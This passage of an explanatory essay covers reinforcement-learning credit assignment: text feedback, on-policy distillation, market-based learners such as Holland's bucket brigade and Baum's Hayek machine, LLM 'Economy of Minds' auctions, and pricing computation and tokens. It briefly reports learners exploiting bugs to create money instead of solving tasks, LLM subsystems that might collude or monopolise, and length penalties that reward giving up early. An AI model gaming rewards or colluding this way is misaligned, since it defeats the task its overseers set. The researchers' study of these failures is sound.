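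The shortage also comes mainly from how rarely the reward arrives, and less from its being a single number. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could see only their own recent actions and the rewards that followed. The agents had to move a point to a target, and the reward at every step depended on the distance between the two. By noticing how the reward changed as they moved, the agents achieved 98.73% of the best possible reward in one dimension, though only 57.18% in six. The experiment shows that a sequence of single numbers can reveal a lot about a simple environment, but it doesn't measure how well a reward teaches, because the reward was also the agents' only view of the world. Byrd and colleagues add that the approach fails if the reward appears only at the target.

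### Comments and teachers

A teacher marking an essay can write "the second paragraph contradicts the first" instead of only giving it a grade. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use comments like this to train language models. The model receives comments only during training, so it has to learn to do without them. In one method, the model answers, reads the comment and answers again, and training then makes its first answers more like its second ones. The other method trains the model to predict the comment as an auxiliary objective.

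A comment helps with credit assignment in a way that a lower grade cannot, because it can identify the step that went wrong. But comments do not rank answers. If one comment criticises an answer's logic and another criticises a different answer's length, someone still has to decide which fault is worse. In the method that predicts comments, the feedback adds information to training but does not define success.

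A stronger model can give even more detailed feedback by scoring every token that a weaker model produces. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the weaker model generates its own attempts and is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts it with reinforcement learning, which teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that the lab's mathematics model reached 70% on a competition test with 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the processor time used to produce the stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* points out that a strong teacher is often unavailable when the aim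 is to go beyond existing models.

Token scores can replace the outcome reward altogether. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that can use a teacher's scores alone or combine them with GRPO. In an initial experiment with no task reward, a model learned to reason more briefly, like its teacher, while keeping its own level of performance. Such training still minimises a single number, the model's total mismatch with its teacher. But a model trained only to match its teacher has no incentive to find a correct answer to which the teacher assigns a low probability. If developers add an outcome reward to correct this, they must decide how much weight to give a correct answer relative to a closer match, just as they must weight each check when they train on several at once.

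## Value as money paid between parts of a learner

Training methods such as GRPO compute credit centrally and apply it to every parameter at once. An agent could instead keep an account for each of its subsystems and transfer credit between them as payment. Value would then be a means of payment as well as a scale and a teaching signal.

Marvin Minsky suggested an economy of this kind in *Magnitude and Marketplace*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He starts with a person choosing a home, who decides how much extra travel to work a mountain view is worth. Minsky thought such exchange rates work because all good things compete for space, time and energy, which are largely interchangeable. For example, finding food takes time, but food keeps a person alive for longer. He proposed that "agencies", his term for groups of simple processes in the brain, could also keep accounts of their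 dealings with one another.

Minsky saw two possible currencies for agencies that had to "pay their way": a chemical in limited supply, or a quantity that exists only as the result of a computation. He suspected that the pleasure of success might be such a currency, but he offered no evidence and no rule for who should pay whom. The choice of currency matters more than he let on, because a chemical runs out as the brain uses it, whereas a computed number is scarce only if the rules for changing it limit its supply.

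### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland published a payment rule in 1985. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how it works. Holland's learner consists of many simple rules, called classifiers, that communicate by posting strings of bits on a shared list. Each classifier has a condition, a message to post when the condition matches, and an amount of money called its strength. The learner repeats the following cycle:

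1. Every classifier whose condition matches a message on the list makes a bid based on its strength.
2. The highest bidders post their own messages, some of which trigger actions in the environment.
3. These winners pay their bids to the classifiers that were active one step earlier and created the conditions for them.
4. If the environment gives a reward, the classifiers active at that moment receive it.
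5. The learner deletes bankrupt classifiers and replaces them with new ones that have some starting money.

Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Money passes back along the line of classifiers, from those that earn a reward to those whose earlier actions led to it.

The payments are easiest to follow when only one subsystem acts at a time. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a Finder that drives to a can, a Gripper that picks it up and a Carrier that takes it to the bin. They bid 4, 7 and 9 in turn, and the Carrier earns a reward of 10.

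| Subsystem | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | 4 to the house | 7 from the Gripper | 3 |
| Gripper | 7 to the Finder | 9 from the Carrier | 2 |
| Carrier | 9 to the Gripper | 10 as reward | 1 |

No subsystem acted before the Finder, so its payment goes to the house, an account outside the market. The three profits add up to 6, which is the reward of 10 minus the opening bid of 4. Every other payment is one subsystem's cost and another's income, so it cancels out of the total. If $b_t$ is the winning bid at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward for that step, the winner's profit is:

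$$\text{profit}_t = r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$$

The Finder never receives reward, but it still makes money because the Gripper will pay for a robot standing next to a can. No one has to work out how much the Finder contributed to the delivery. But the bids have to be in the same unit as the reward, so this kind of market assumes a common scale from the start.

### How a price becomes an estimate of value

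In the simplest version of Holland's scheme, each classifier bids a fixed share of its wealth. If the share is a tenth, a Finder that bids 4 must have 40. After a profit of 3 it has 43, so its next bid is 4.3. The bid has moved a tenth of the way from 4 towards the 7 that the Finder received. Every bid moves towards the income it brings in this way, just as an agent corrects a value estimate with a temporal-difference error.

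Competition has a similar effect even if no subsystem ever changes its bid. Suppose a second Carrier, just as good as the first, enters with a bid of 9.5. It wins, pays 9.5 and earns 10. Further Carriers can enter profitably at any bid below 10, but one that bids 11 loses 1 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. Once Carriers pay almost 10, a Gripper can also afford to pay almost 10, and then so can a Finder. If only 60% of deliveries succeed, the average reward is 6 and the same process pushes the bids towards 6, so the price of control still estimates the reward to come.

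If each payment shrinks by a factor of 0.9 on its way back, the Carrier's bid approaches 10, the Gripper's 9 and the Finder's 8.1. These are the values of states C, B and A in the earlier three-state example. Once prices reach these levels, even an indispensable subsystem makes no profit.

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes three effects of such a price mechanism. Each subsystem's price comes to estimate the future reward from using it, the subsystem with the highest estimate gets control, and a new subsystem can enter only if it is worth more than its direct competitors.

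A price of this kind can't also signal urgency. A programmer might give a battery alarm a bid of 20 so that it interrupts everything else. If the next subsystem pays only 8 for control, the alarm loses 12 each time and soon goes bankrupt. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a chain is stable only if each bid is, on average, lower than the next. Many programs people would naturally write are therefore unstable. A lower bid would work for the alarm. If carrying on with a low battery leads to a state worth 2, and recharging leads to one worth 8, the alarm can win with any bid between the two and still make a profit.

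### Why money has to be conserved

All of this depends on one subsystem's payment being another's income. Holland's system did not enforce this rule, and Kwee and colleagues explain that money could appear out of nothing and cause inflation. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a market in which the total amount of money changed only when the environment paid a reward or subsystems consumed money.

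Suppose a faulty rule charges each winner 7 but credits the previous winner with 8. A subsystem that opens the gripper and another that closes it could then pass control back and forth, together gaining 1 with each exchange. After 1,000 exchanges they would have gained 1,000 without touching a can, and they could outbid every useful subsystem. Under a correct rule, their payments to each other would cancel out, so the pair could get richer only from rewards or from payments by other subsystems.

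Whenever Baum and Durdanovic's learner could create money, sometimes because of bugs in their code, it learned to do that and stopped solving problems. When a tax on computation instead drained money from the system too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

According to Kwee and colleagues, Schmidhuber's system conserved money but still let subsystems take it from one another and use it in ways that did nothing for the system as a whole. Holland's system had a similar weakness because several classifiers were active at once and shared any reward. A classifier could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made things worse.

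### The Hayek machine

In Eric Baum's Hayek machine, one subsystem at a time owns the whole environment. Baum named the machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge that no central authority could collect. Only the owner may act, and it receives any reward until it sells the environment to the highest bidder. It can keep control by making the highest bid itself, which costs nothing because it pays itself. If every trade is voluntary in this sense, money is conserved, and subsystems accept only profitable trades, a new subsystem can make money only by increasing the whole system's reward from the environment. The subsystems start as random programs, which also accept unprofitable trades. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that bankruptcy would remove those that traded badly.

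In Hayek, a subsystem simulates what its program would do in the current state and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if that is less. It can therefore bid high in one state and low in another, unlike a classifier that always bids a tenth of its wealth. A subsystem with more than ten times the standard starting capital pays for a mutated copy of itself and later collects about a tenth of the copy's profits. If a subsystem's wealth falls below the starting capital, the system deletes it and returns the remaining money to its creator.

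The main test was Blocks World, a simulated task with four stacks of coloured blocks. The learner had to copy the first stack by moving blocks between the other three, and then declare that it was done. It received a reward only if the copy was correct. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours, and hundreds of subsystems might act in turn before the reward arrived.

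The population had divided into specialised roles. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about 1,000 "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and "closers" declared the task finished. Each stacker's bid rose roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks its move would leave, so the auction gave control to the stacker whose move made the most progress.

The programs could count those blocks because Baum and Durdanovic had hand-written a function to do it. Without the function, the learner found a rough substitute and solved problems with about 50 blocks. In another version it discovered the exact function, but its calculations were so slow that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems. Both versions still beat the alternatives in Baum and Durdanovic's own tests. A neural network trained with temporal-difference learning managed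 four blocks without the counting function and eight with it, on an easier version of the task. An earlier Hayek machine had learned to solve problems of any size, but Baum says in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) that it needed intermediate rewards as well as simple features.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They published the bids from one solution, which earned a reward of 13. The ledger below follows from those bids.

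| Subsystem | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The price rose as the car got closer to the exit. A1198 acted twice in a row, paying itself the second time. It lost money on this puzzle because it had bid slightly too much, but it made a profit on others. In failed attempts the bids stayed low. The learner solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all its runs, but never more than nine in the same run. It also made good early progress on Rubik's cube, then stopped improving after a few days because each further step required a longer piece of code than mutation was likely to produce.

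A control experiment provides the best evidence that the market rules mattered. Baum and Durdanovic chose each winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, and kept everything else the same. The owner could then lose control even if it made the highest bid. This version never solved a Blocks World problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

### A reimplementation with memory

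In 2001, Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later Hayek machine and had much less success. Their version usually got stuck at stacks of five blocks, and they concluded that keeping the system stable "still seems to remain an art". When they installed five rules known to solve any stack, the machine reached a height of 30 within 1,000 problems, but progress was much slower when they allowed new subsystems to enter. Each new subsystem automatically bid slightly more than the others, so it won its first auction and disrupted a working solution.

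Kwee and colleagues had more success with memory. In a small maze, the agent began on the left or the right and had to reach food in the middle. It could see only which of the four neighbouring squares were walls. Two squares looked identical, but the agent had to go east from one and west from the other. The researchers added one bit, which subsystems could read and change. After about 1,000 attempts, the agent was setting the bit to 0 on the left and 1 on the right before it reached the identical-looking squares.

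Changing a bit earns no reward, so this is a good test of whether payments can credit useful preparation. The population grew to 1,000 or more, then shrank to eight subsystems that each bid 100, the reward for reaching the food. A subsystem that set the bit bought control for 100 and sold it for 100, so it made no profit. But this version deleted subsystems for inactivity, so the subsystem survived as long as the solution used it.

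Kwee and colleagues also adjusted the bids directly by temporal-difference learning to speed up convergence. Their result therefore shows that prices can carry credit back to a memory step, but not that competition alone would have produced those prices.

### Second-price auctions and cloned bidders

A subsystem that pays its own bid has a reason to bid less than control is worth to it. If acting is worth 8 and the best rival bids 6, the subsystem can win with a bid of 6.01 and keep a profit of almost 2, but bidding the full 8 would leave no profit. The best bid therefore depends on the rivals' bids. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

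In this auction, a subsystem that values the item at 8 does best by bidding 8. If the highest rival bid is 6, the subsystem pays 6 and makes a profit of 2 with any winning bid. If the highest rival bid is 9, it could win by bidding 10, but it would pay 9 for something worth 8. Bidding the true value is never worse than bidding anything else, whatever the others bid.

This argument assumes that each subsystem already knows what control is worth. In a chain of auctions, that depends on how much the next winner bids:

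$$\text{profit}_t = r_t + \gamma\,b^{\text{highest}}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t$$

Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no subsystem can gain by changing only its own bids. Each subsystem bids the expected return from acting now, assuming that the best subsystem acts at every later step. The highest bidder in each state is the subsystem that an optimal policy would choose, so the whole agent acts optimally even though each subsystem maximizes only its own profit.

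The formula does not conserve money, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the bids are 100 and 2, the seller receives 98 more than the buyer pays, before any discounting. Chang and colleagues therefore give every subsystem a clone with the same abilities. The top two bids are then equal at the honest equilibrium, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

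Their proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but not that learning will reach it. There are also bad equilibria. Suppose control is worth 1 to one subsystem and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. Clones alone don't remove this equilibrium, since one of them can bid 100 while all the others bid 0. They do help if both clones learn the same bidding rule, as they did in one of the experiments, because then they overbid together and the winner has to pay the other's high bid. The theory also assumes a fixed set of subsystems with fixed abilities, so it does not cover the entry and bankruptcy that drove learning in the Hayek machine.

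In the experiments, each subsystem learned its bids by ordinary reinforcement learning, with its own profit as the reward. One test used a row of six states, with a reward of 0.8 at the far end and no reward before that. Learners without clones failed to find the best policy. The fastest learner had clones and conserved money exactly, by paying the seller the second-highest bid. When the seller received the highest bid instead, a bubble formed in which the subsystem that moved away from the goal outbid the one that moved towards it.

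In another test, set in a grid with two rooms, the subsystems were three skills the agent had already learned, one for opening a door and one for reaching each of two goals. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from one goal to the other, the market adapted much faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills. Fewer of the market's parameters changed, and they changed by smaller amounts. This fits the idea that local payments leave unrelated parts of an agent undisturbed, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

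### Language models that bid for control

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) applied the bucket brigade to language models. All the subsystems in a task use the same model, whose parameters never change, so they differ only in their prompts. One prompt determines when a subsystem should act and another what it should do. Each subsystem also has wealth and a fixed bid. In every round, the highest bidder among those ready to act pays the previous winner, or the house if there was none, and receives any reward.

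Between tasks, subsystems may have to pay rent, and the system deletes any that go bankrupt. It writes new prompts by varying the prompts of the richest subsystems and trying to correct the prompts of failed ones. After training, payments stop, and the bids only determine which subsystem acts.

No subsystem estimates how valuable it is to act. The first time a new subsystem is ready to act, the system sets that subsystem's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it a trial. The bid never changes after that. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose the bids, giving every subsystem the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's scheme, but the fixed rule worked best.

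They argue that the surviving bids nevertheless come to approximate values, because subsystems that bid too much go bankrupt, while useful ones that bid too little attract competitors that bid slightly more. They prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation never ends up above the best available subsystem's expected income, and falls short of it by at most the largest premium that a newcomer adds. The proof assumes that good newcomers keep arriving and that incomes are stable over time. The assumption of stable incomes is strong, because most of a subsystem's income is the next winner's bid, which changes while the market is still settling. A subsystem also bids the same amount whenever it is ready to act, so its bid can't rise as a solution gets closer, the way the stackers' bids did in Blocks World.

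Qi and colleagues tested the system on five tasks. They limited each subsystem, for example by giving it only one tool or allowing only short answers, and compared the results with those of unrestricted models and other methods.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted model |
| Finance-Agent-Bench, questions about company filings | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best run | 45.0%, one model with every tool; 50.0%, several models debating |
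| FrontierScience-Research, open-ended science problems | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best, unrestricted models that evolve together |
| Accelerator design, energy use times delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted model; 80.2, a specialised search method |
| Cloudcast, data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930, an evolutionary coding program |

For mathematics, Qi and colleagues' main reported result is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, but 57.0% was the score of the best run in their tests of the system's settings. The mean was 43.9%, far above the starting point but below the 51.9% officially reported for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, working alone. On average, the market made up for much of the handicap that its designers had imposed on the subsystems, but it didn't beat the unrestricted model. With Gemma-2-9B, the main reported score rose from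 4.2% to 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for that model alone, a gap too small to support a strong claim.

The finance and science tests had only 20 tasks each, so a difference of ten percentage points is about two tasks. In accelerator design, which means arranging calculations on a specialised chip, one unrestricted language model had already achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over the specialised method. Cloudcast, in which the system rewrites a program that routes data between cloud providers, is better evidence for the market. The market's average cost was 28% below that of the evolutionary program, and repeated attempts by several models without a market got no lower than 999.

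To find out which parts of the system mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time on the finance task.

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without new prompts based on failures | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Without new prompts based on successes | 33.5% | 60.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, roughly one test task, whereas removing either source of new prompts lowered it by at least 19 points. Most of the gain on this task seems to come from rewriting prompts. Money still affects that process, because wealth determines which prompts the system copies and which it replaces. But these results provide little evidence that selling control step by step is better than choosing subsystems in some other way.

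Performance also depended on how much money was in circulation. In the mathematics task, increasing the rent tenfold reduced the mean to 41.8%, cutting rewards to a fifth reduced it to 39.0%, and quadrupling rewards reduced it to 40.9%. Trades between subsystems conserve money, but in the procedure Qi and colleagues describe, new subsystems start with money that does not come from their parents. Baum and Durdanovic had found that adding new subsystems with outside money destroyed cooperation. This economy may survive because rent and the opening payments to the house remove money again, but removing money this way also means that the amounts need tuning.

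One subsystem could in principle take over. Qi and colleagues tested this on the finance task by adding a subsystem with access to every tool. Its descendants briefly multiplied, but only one was left at the end, while specialists in particular tools grew to between five and eight copies. In the science task, successive versions of a single problem-solving prompt were responsible for nine of the 11 successful training attempts. That prompt had gradually acquired checks that a separate verifier used to perform, so the system needed less cooperation as it improved.

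A group of subsystems might also cooperate against the rest. Payments within the group cancel out, so bankruptcy removes its members only if the group as a whole loses money in its dealings with the rest. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a group that breaks even could survive indefinitely or become a monopoly.

### Markets with more than one good

In every market so far, the winner buys control of the entire environment, so only one subsystem acts at a time and each must judge the value of everything. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls this a "deep" market. It proposes a "wide" market, in which subsystems buy and sell parts of the environment, called goods. Many subsystems can then act at once, and each needs to value only the goods it uses.

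Suppose a subsystem turns a unit of ore into half a unit of steel and a tenth of a unit of gravel. If steel sells for 20 and gravel for 5, the subsystem can pay up to 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.5 for the ore. A supplier of ore can use that price to work out what to pay for its own inputs, and so on back through the market. Each step multiplies each output's price by the amount of that output gained from a little more input, and adds up the results. Backpropagation does the same calculation, so it can compute the market's prices once the trading relationships are fixed.

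Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can perform the same calculation as a standard type of neural network. In their construction, each layer becomes a subsystem, and only subsystems with the right parameters start with any money. A market can therefore represent a trained network, but the proof gives no reason to think that trading would have found those parameters.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that a market could do things that training a fixed network does not, such as using more steps on harder problems and changing its own structure as it learns. With the right incentives, a trader could even profit by improving one of the system's settings. They suggest starting with markets of language models that take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, which is close to what Qi and colleagues later built.

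They acknowledge several obstacles. Trying out subsystems blindly is inefficient compared with following a gradient, and the market has to store many more subsystems than it ends up using. With several goods, prices at which supply equals demand can be very hard to compute, and it is unclear how to define ownership when subsystems see only part of the environment. They also call for proofs of when such markets converge on good behaviour. If every part of an agent is differentiable, these are serious difficulties to take on for information that backpropagation already provides. Payments are more likely to be useful for parts that have no gradient to follow, such as written prompts and calls to outside tools.

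## How value sets the price of more processing

In a bidding system, subsystems offer value for the right to act. An agent of any design also has to decide whether to act now or think for longer. More thinking usually improves the decision but takes time the agent could have spent on something else. Value can help with this choice too, if the benefit of thinking and the value of the time it takes are on the same scale.

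### When another second of search is worth its cost

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. The value of a computation *c* is then the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of computing:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i^{\text{after } c}\big] - \max_i \mu_i^{\text{now}} - \text{cost}(c)$$

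Here $\mu_i$ is the agent's estimate of the value of action *i*. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and take the action that looks best. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to work in the 1960s by Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control search in chess.

Suppose that acting now is worth 6, one second of search raises this to 6.8, and another second raises it to 7.1.

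| Search | Expected value of the choice | Minus time at 0.5 a second | Minus time at 1.0 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 second | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 seconds | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

If each extra second of processing means giving up 0.5 in reward, the agent should take the first extra second, which adds 0.8, but not the next, which adds only 0.3. If each second means giving up 1.0, it should take neither.

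Search has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the left path is worth 6, and the right path has a one-fifth chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 3. The right path is worth 4.4 on average, so without searching the agent goes left. If a second of search reveals what the right path is worth, the agent will switch to it one time in five, and its expected result is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, up from 6. If the right path could never be worth more than 6, the same search would produce just as much information but have no value.

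Choosing what to simulate differs from choosing what to try in the world. Trying a disastrous move loses reward, but simulating it takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that search programs often borrow rules designed for real trials. These rules make the programs examine bad-looking options too rarely and don't specify when to stop searching.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as its own Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation has a small negative reward. When the agent stops computing, it receives the value of the action it then takes. The return is therefore a single number, the value of that action minus the total penalty for the computations.

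Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the reward deducted for each computation. If knowing everything would raise the expected reward from 6 to 8, an agent that loses 0.5 for each second of search should expect to search for at most four seconds. A particular search may last much longer, because one more simulation can remain worthwhile when evidence for and against an option keeps cancelling out. Even an agent that follows the best policy will therefore sometimes lose more reward to searching than the decision was worth.

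Russell and Wefald tested the approach on the board game Othello. Their program picked the search steps with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a standard search method that used the same function to evaluate positions, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

The subtraction in the formula makes sense only if the gain and the price of time are in the same unit. If the values in the example double and the price stays at 0.5, extending the search from one second to two adds 0.6 and becomes worthwhile. The price has to double too to leave the agent's choice unchanged.

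### The average reward rate as the price of time

The opportunity cost of a second is the reward the agent could otherwise have earned in it. An agent that faces a long series of similar decisions can estimate this from its average reward per second. In the table below, the agent repeats the same choice, with the same gains from search as before, but the chosen action takes 5, 10 or 30 seconds to carry out.

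| Time to act | Reward per second with no search | With 1 second | With 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | **1.20** | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| 10 seconds | 0.60 | **0.62** | 0.59 |
| 30 seconds | 0.200 | 0.219 | **0.222** |

In each row, the highest reward rate is also the amount of reward the agent gives up for each second it spends searching. When that rate is 0.62 a second, the agent should search for only one second, because the first second adds 0.8 and the next adds 0.3. When actions are quick, the agent earns 1.20 a second and shouldn't search at all. When they are slow, the rate is low enough that it should search for the full two seconds. The rate depends on how the agent spends its time, so the agent has to work out both together, which it can do approximately by keeping a running average of its rewards.

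Niv, Daw and colleagues (2007), in *Tonic dopamine*, used this price to explain how fast animals work. In their model, a rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever, and the time τ to spend on it. Taking longer costs $\tau\bar{R}$ in forgone reward, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per second after subtracting the costs of acting. Moving faster costs energy, which the model writes as $C_v/\tau$. When the time taken doesn't affect what happens next, the total cost is lowest at:

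$$\tau^* = \sqrt{C_v/\bar{R}}$$

If $C_v$ is 4, the best time is 2 seconds when the average reward rate is 1 per second, and 1 second when the rate is 4 per second. By the formula of Niv and colleagues, the rate has to quadruple to halve the best time, although they describe the time as inversely proportional to the rate.

The formula applies to every action. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its average reward rate is higher and it gives up more reward with each second an action takes. It should therefore hurry even when it grooms, because grooming delays the next meal. Niv and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why hungry rats do everything faster.

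Niv and colleagues also proposed that the brain tracks the average reward rate through its background level of dopamine. Short bursts of dopamine resemble temporal-difference errors, and a slow average of those errors would reflect how much reward has been arriving. In an earlier experiment, rats that had lost dopamine in one brain region pressed a lever much less, especially when each pellet required many presses. Niv and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation by lowering the average reward rate by 60%, which makes the optimal time to spend on each press about 1.6 times as long. The effect seemed small when each press earned a pellet, but only because the simulated rats spent most of the session eating.

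A later experiment with healthy people contradicts the dopamine part of the theory. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* compared a task in which extra effort saved time with one in which it earned more reward. According to its computational model, changing dopamine affected how much effort a given reward was worth, but not the opportunity cost of time. This could also explain the rats' behaviour, since an animal that values food less relative to effort would press less.

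The prediction about speed has more support. Griffiths and Beierholm (2017), in *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor*, found that people responded faster as the overall rate of reward rose and more slowly as the overall rate of punishment rose, although an immediate threat of punishment sped them up. The results in *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* fit less well. Slower movements lowered the participants' reward rate, which should have reduced the value of time and lengthened decisions, but some participants shortened their decisions.

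### Mental effort as a price

Careful thought also occupies attention and working memory, which people can use for only a few things at once. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort reflects the opportunity cost of occupying them. That same year, Amitai Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobes, helps set how much mental control to apply. In their theory, the value of a given amount of control is its expected payoff minus its cost, which Kurzban's theory explains as an opportunity cost.

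Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide* (2015), connect these theories with the average reward rate. They consider cases where a person can either follow a default response or override it, such as keeping a hand in icy water for payment. Calculating the exact costs and benefits of overriding it would be difficult, so they suggest that the brain uses a rough substitute:

$$\text{net benefit of control} \approx \text{controllability} - \text{average reward}$$

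Controllability measures how much one's choices matter, for example by the difference between the best action and a typical one. If three actions are worth 2, 4 and 9, the best is worth 4 more than the average of 5. If identifying the best action takes three seconds and the average reward is 1 per second, that time would otherwise earn 3, so the effort is worthwhile. At 2 per second, it would earn 6, so the default is better. The formula doesn't include the three seconds because it treats that time as a fixed block. Boureau and colleagues call the formula a cartoon summary. It also leaves out investments that bring benefits later, such as training an employee.

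The idea explains some familiar behaviour. A rat trained extensively to press a lever for food will keep pressing it even when it no longer wants the food. Working out the consequences each time would prevent this mistake, but a long-practised habit is usually right, so the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the delay. Similarly, an animal that has had no control over electric shocks may stop trying to avoid them, even once it can, because there is no point in thinking about choices that seem to make no difference.

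Boureau and colleagues also review evidence that people treat mental effort like other costs. Payment makes people less likely to avoid demanding tasks, and people divide their time between paid mental work and an easier unpaid task roughly as economists' models of labour and leisure predict. Researchers can put a price on effort by finding how much extra money makes someone choose a harder task. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* similarly proposes measuring people's dislike of such effort by the reward they forgo to avoid it. These results show that people trade effort against money, but they would do so whatever made effort unpleasant, so the results are weaker evidence that the cost is an opportunity cost. It is also unclear why an opportunity cost would rise with time on a task, as it must to explain fatigue.

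A single objective can lead to different kinds of adjustment. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger rewards for correct answers made people respond faster without losing accuracy, while larger penalties for errors made them slower and more accurate. The paper explains both results with a model in which people maximise reward per unit of time, with a deduction for effort. In the model, larger rewards lead people to pay closer attention, and larger penalties lead them to wait for more evidence.

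An agent can also weigh memory use against reward. *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning* describes a learner that incurs a penalty for storing its value estimates precisely. It keeps more precise estimates where they have more effect on total reward.

### Charging language models for tokens

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so developers can charge it by the token. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

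$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha L$$

$L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Under this reward, the model should continue as long as another token raises the expected task reward by more than $\alpha$, the same rule as for seconds of search.

The choice of α matters a great deal. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time with 500 tokens and 97% of the time with 4,000. It solves a hard problem 5% of the time by guessing after 100 tokens and 30% of the time with 4,000. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

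| Price per 1,000 tokens | Easy problem: short / long | Hard problem: short / long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.950 / **0.966** | 0.050 / **0.296** |
| 0.05 | **0.925** / 0.770 | 0.045 / **0.100** |
| 0.2 | **0.850** / 0.170 | **0.030** / −0.500 |

At the lowest price, the model uses 3,500 extra tokens on the easy problem to raise its success rate by two percentage points. At the middle price, it skips those tokens but still works on the hard problem. At the highest price, guessing on the hard problem earns a higher net reward than working on it, so the model's success rate there falls from 30% to 5%. Any price between about 0.006 and 0.064 would produce the right behaviour on both problems.

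The training method can also change how strongly extra tokens count against an answer. The original version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so even a tiny penalty per token can have a large effect. If all four answers to a question are correct and one is 100 tokens shorter than the rest, training favours it as strongly as if it had been the only correct one. Training favours the shorter answer just as strongly when all four are wrong, which rewards the model for giving up sooner.

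Instead of fixing the price, developers can fix a budget and let the price adjust. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises task reward subject to a limit $B$ on the average length of responses. The standard way to do this is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r - \lambda\,\tfrac{L-B}{B}\Big]$$

and to raise λ when responses are too long on average and lower it when they are short enough. The limit applies to the average, so the model can use more tokens on an olympiad problem and fewer on simple arithmetic. *LACONIC* warns that this charge can drive a model towards extremely short responses. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and λ at 0.2, a response of 1,500 tokens loses 0.1, but one of 200 tokens gains 0.16, so the model has a reason to keep cutting even when it is well within the budget.

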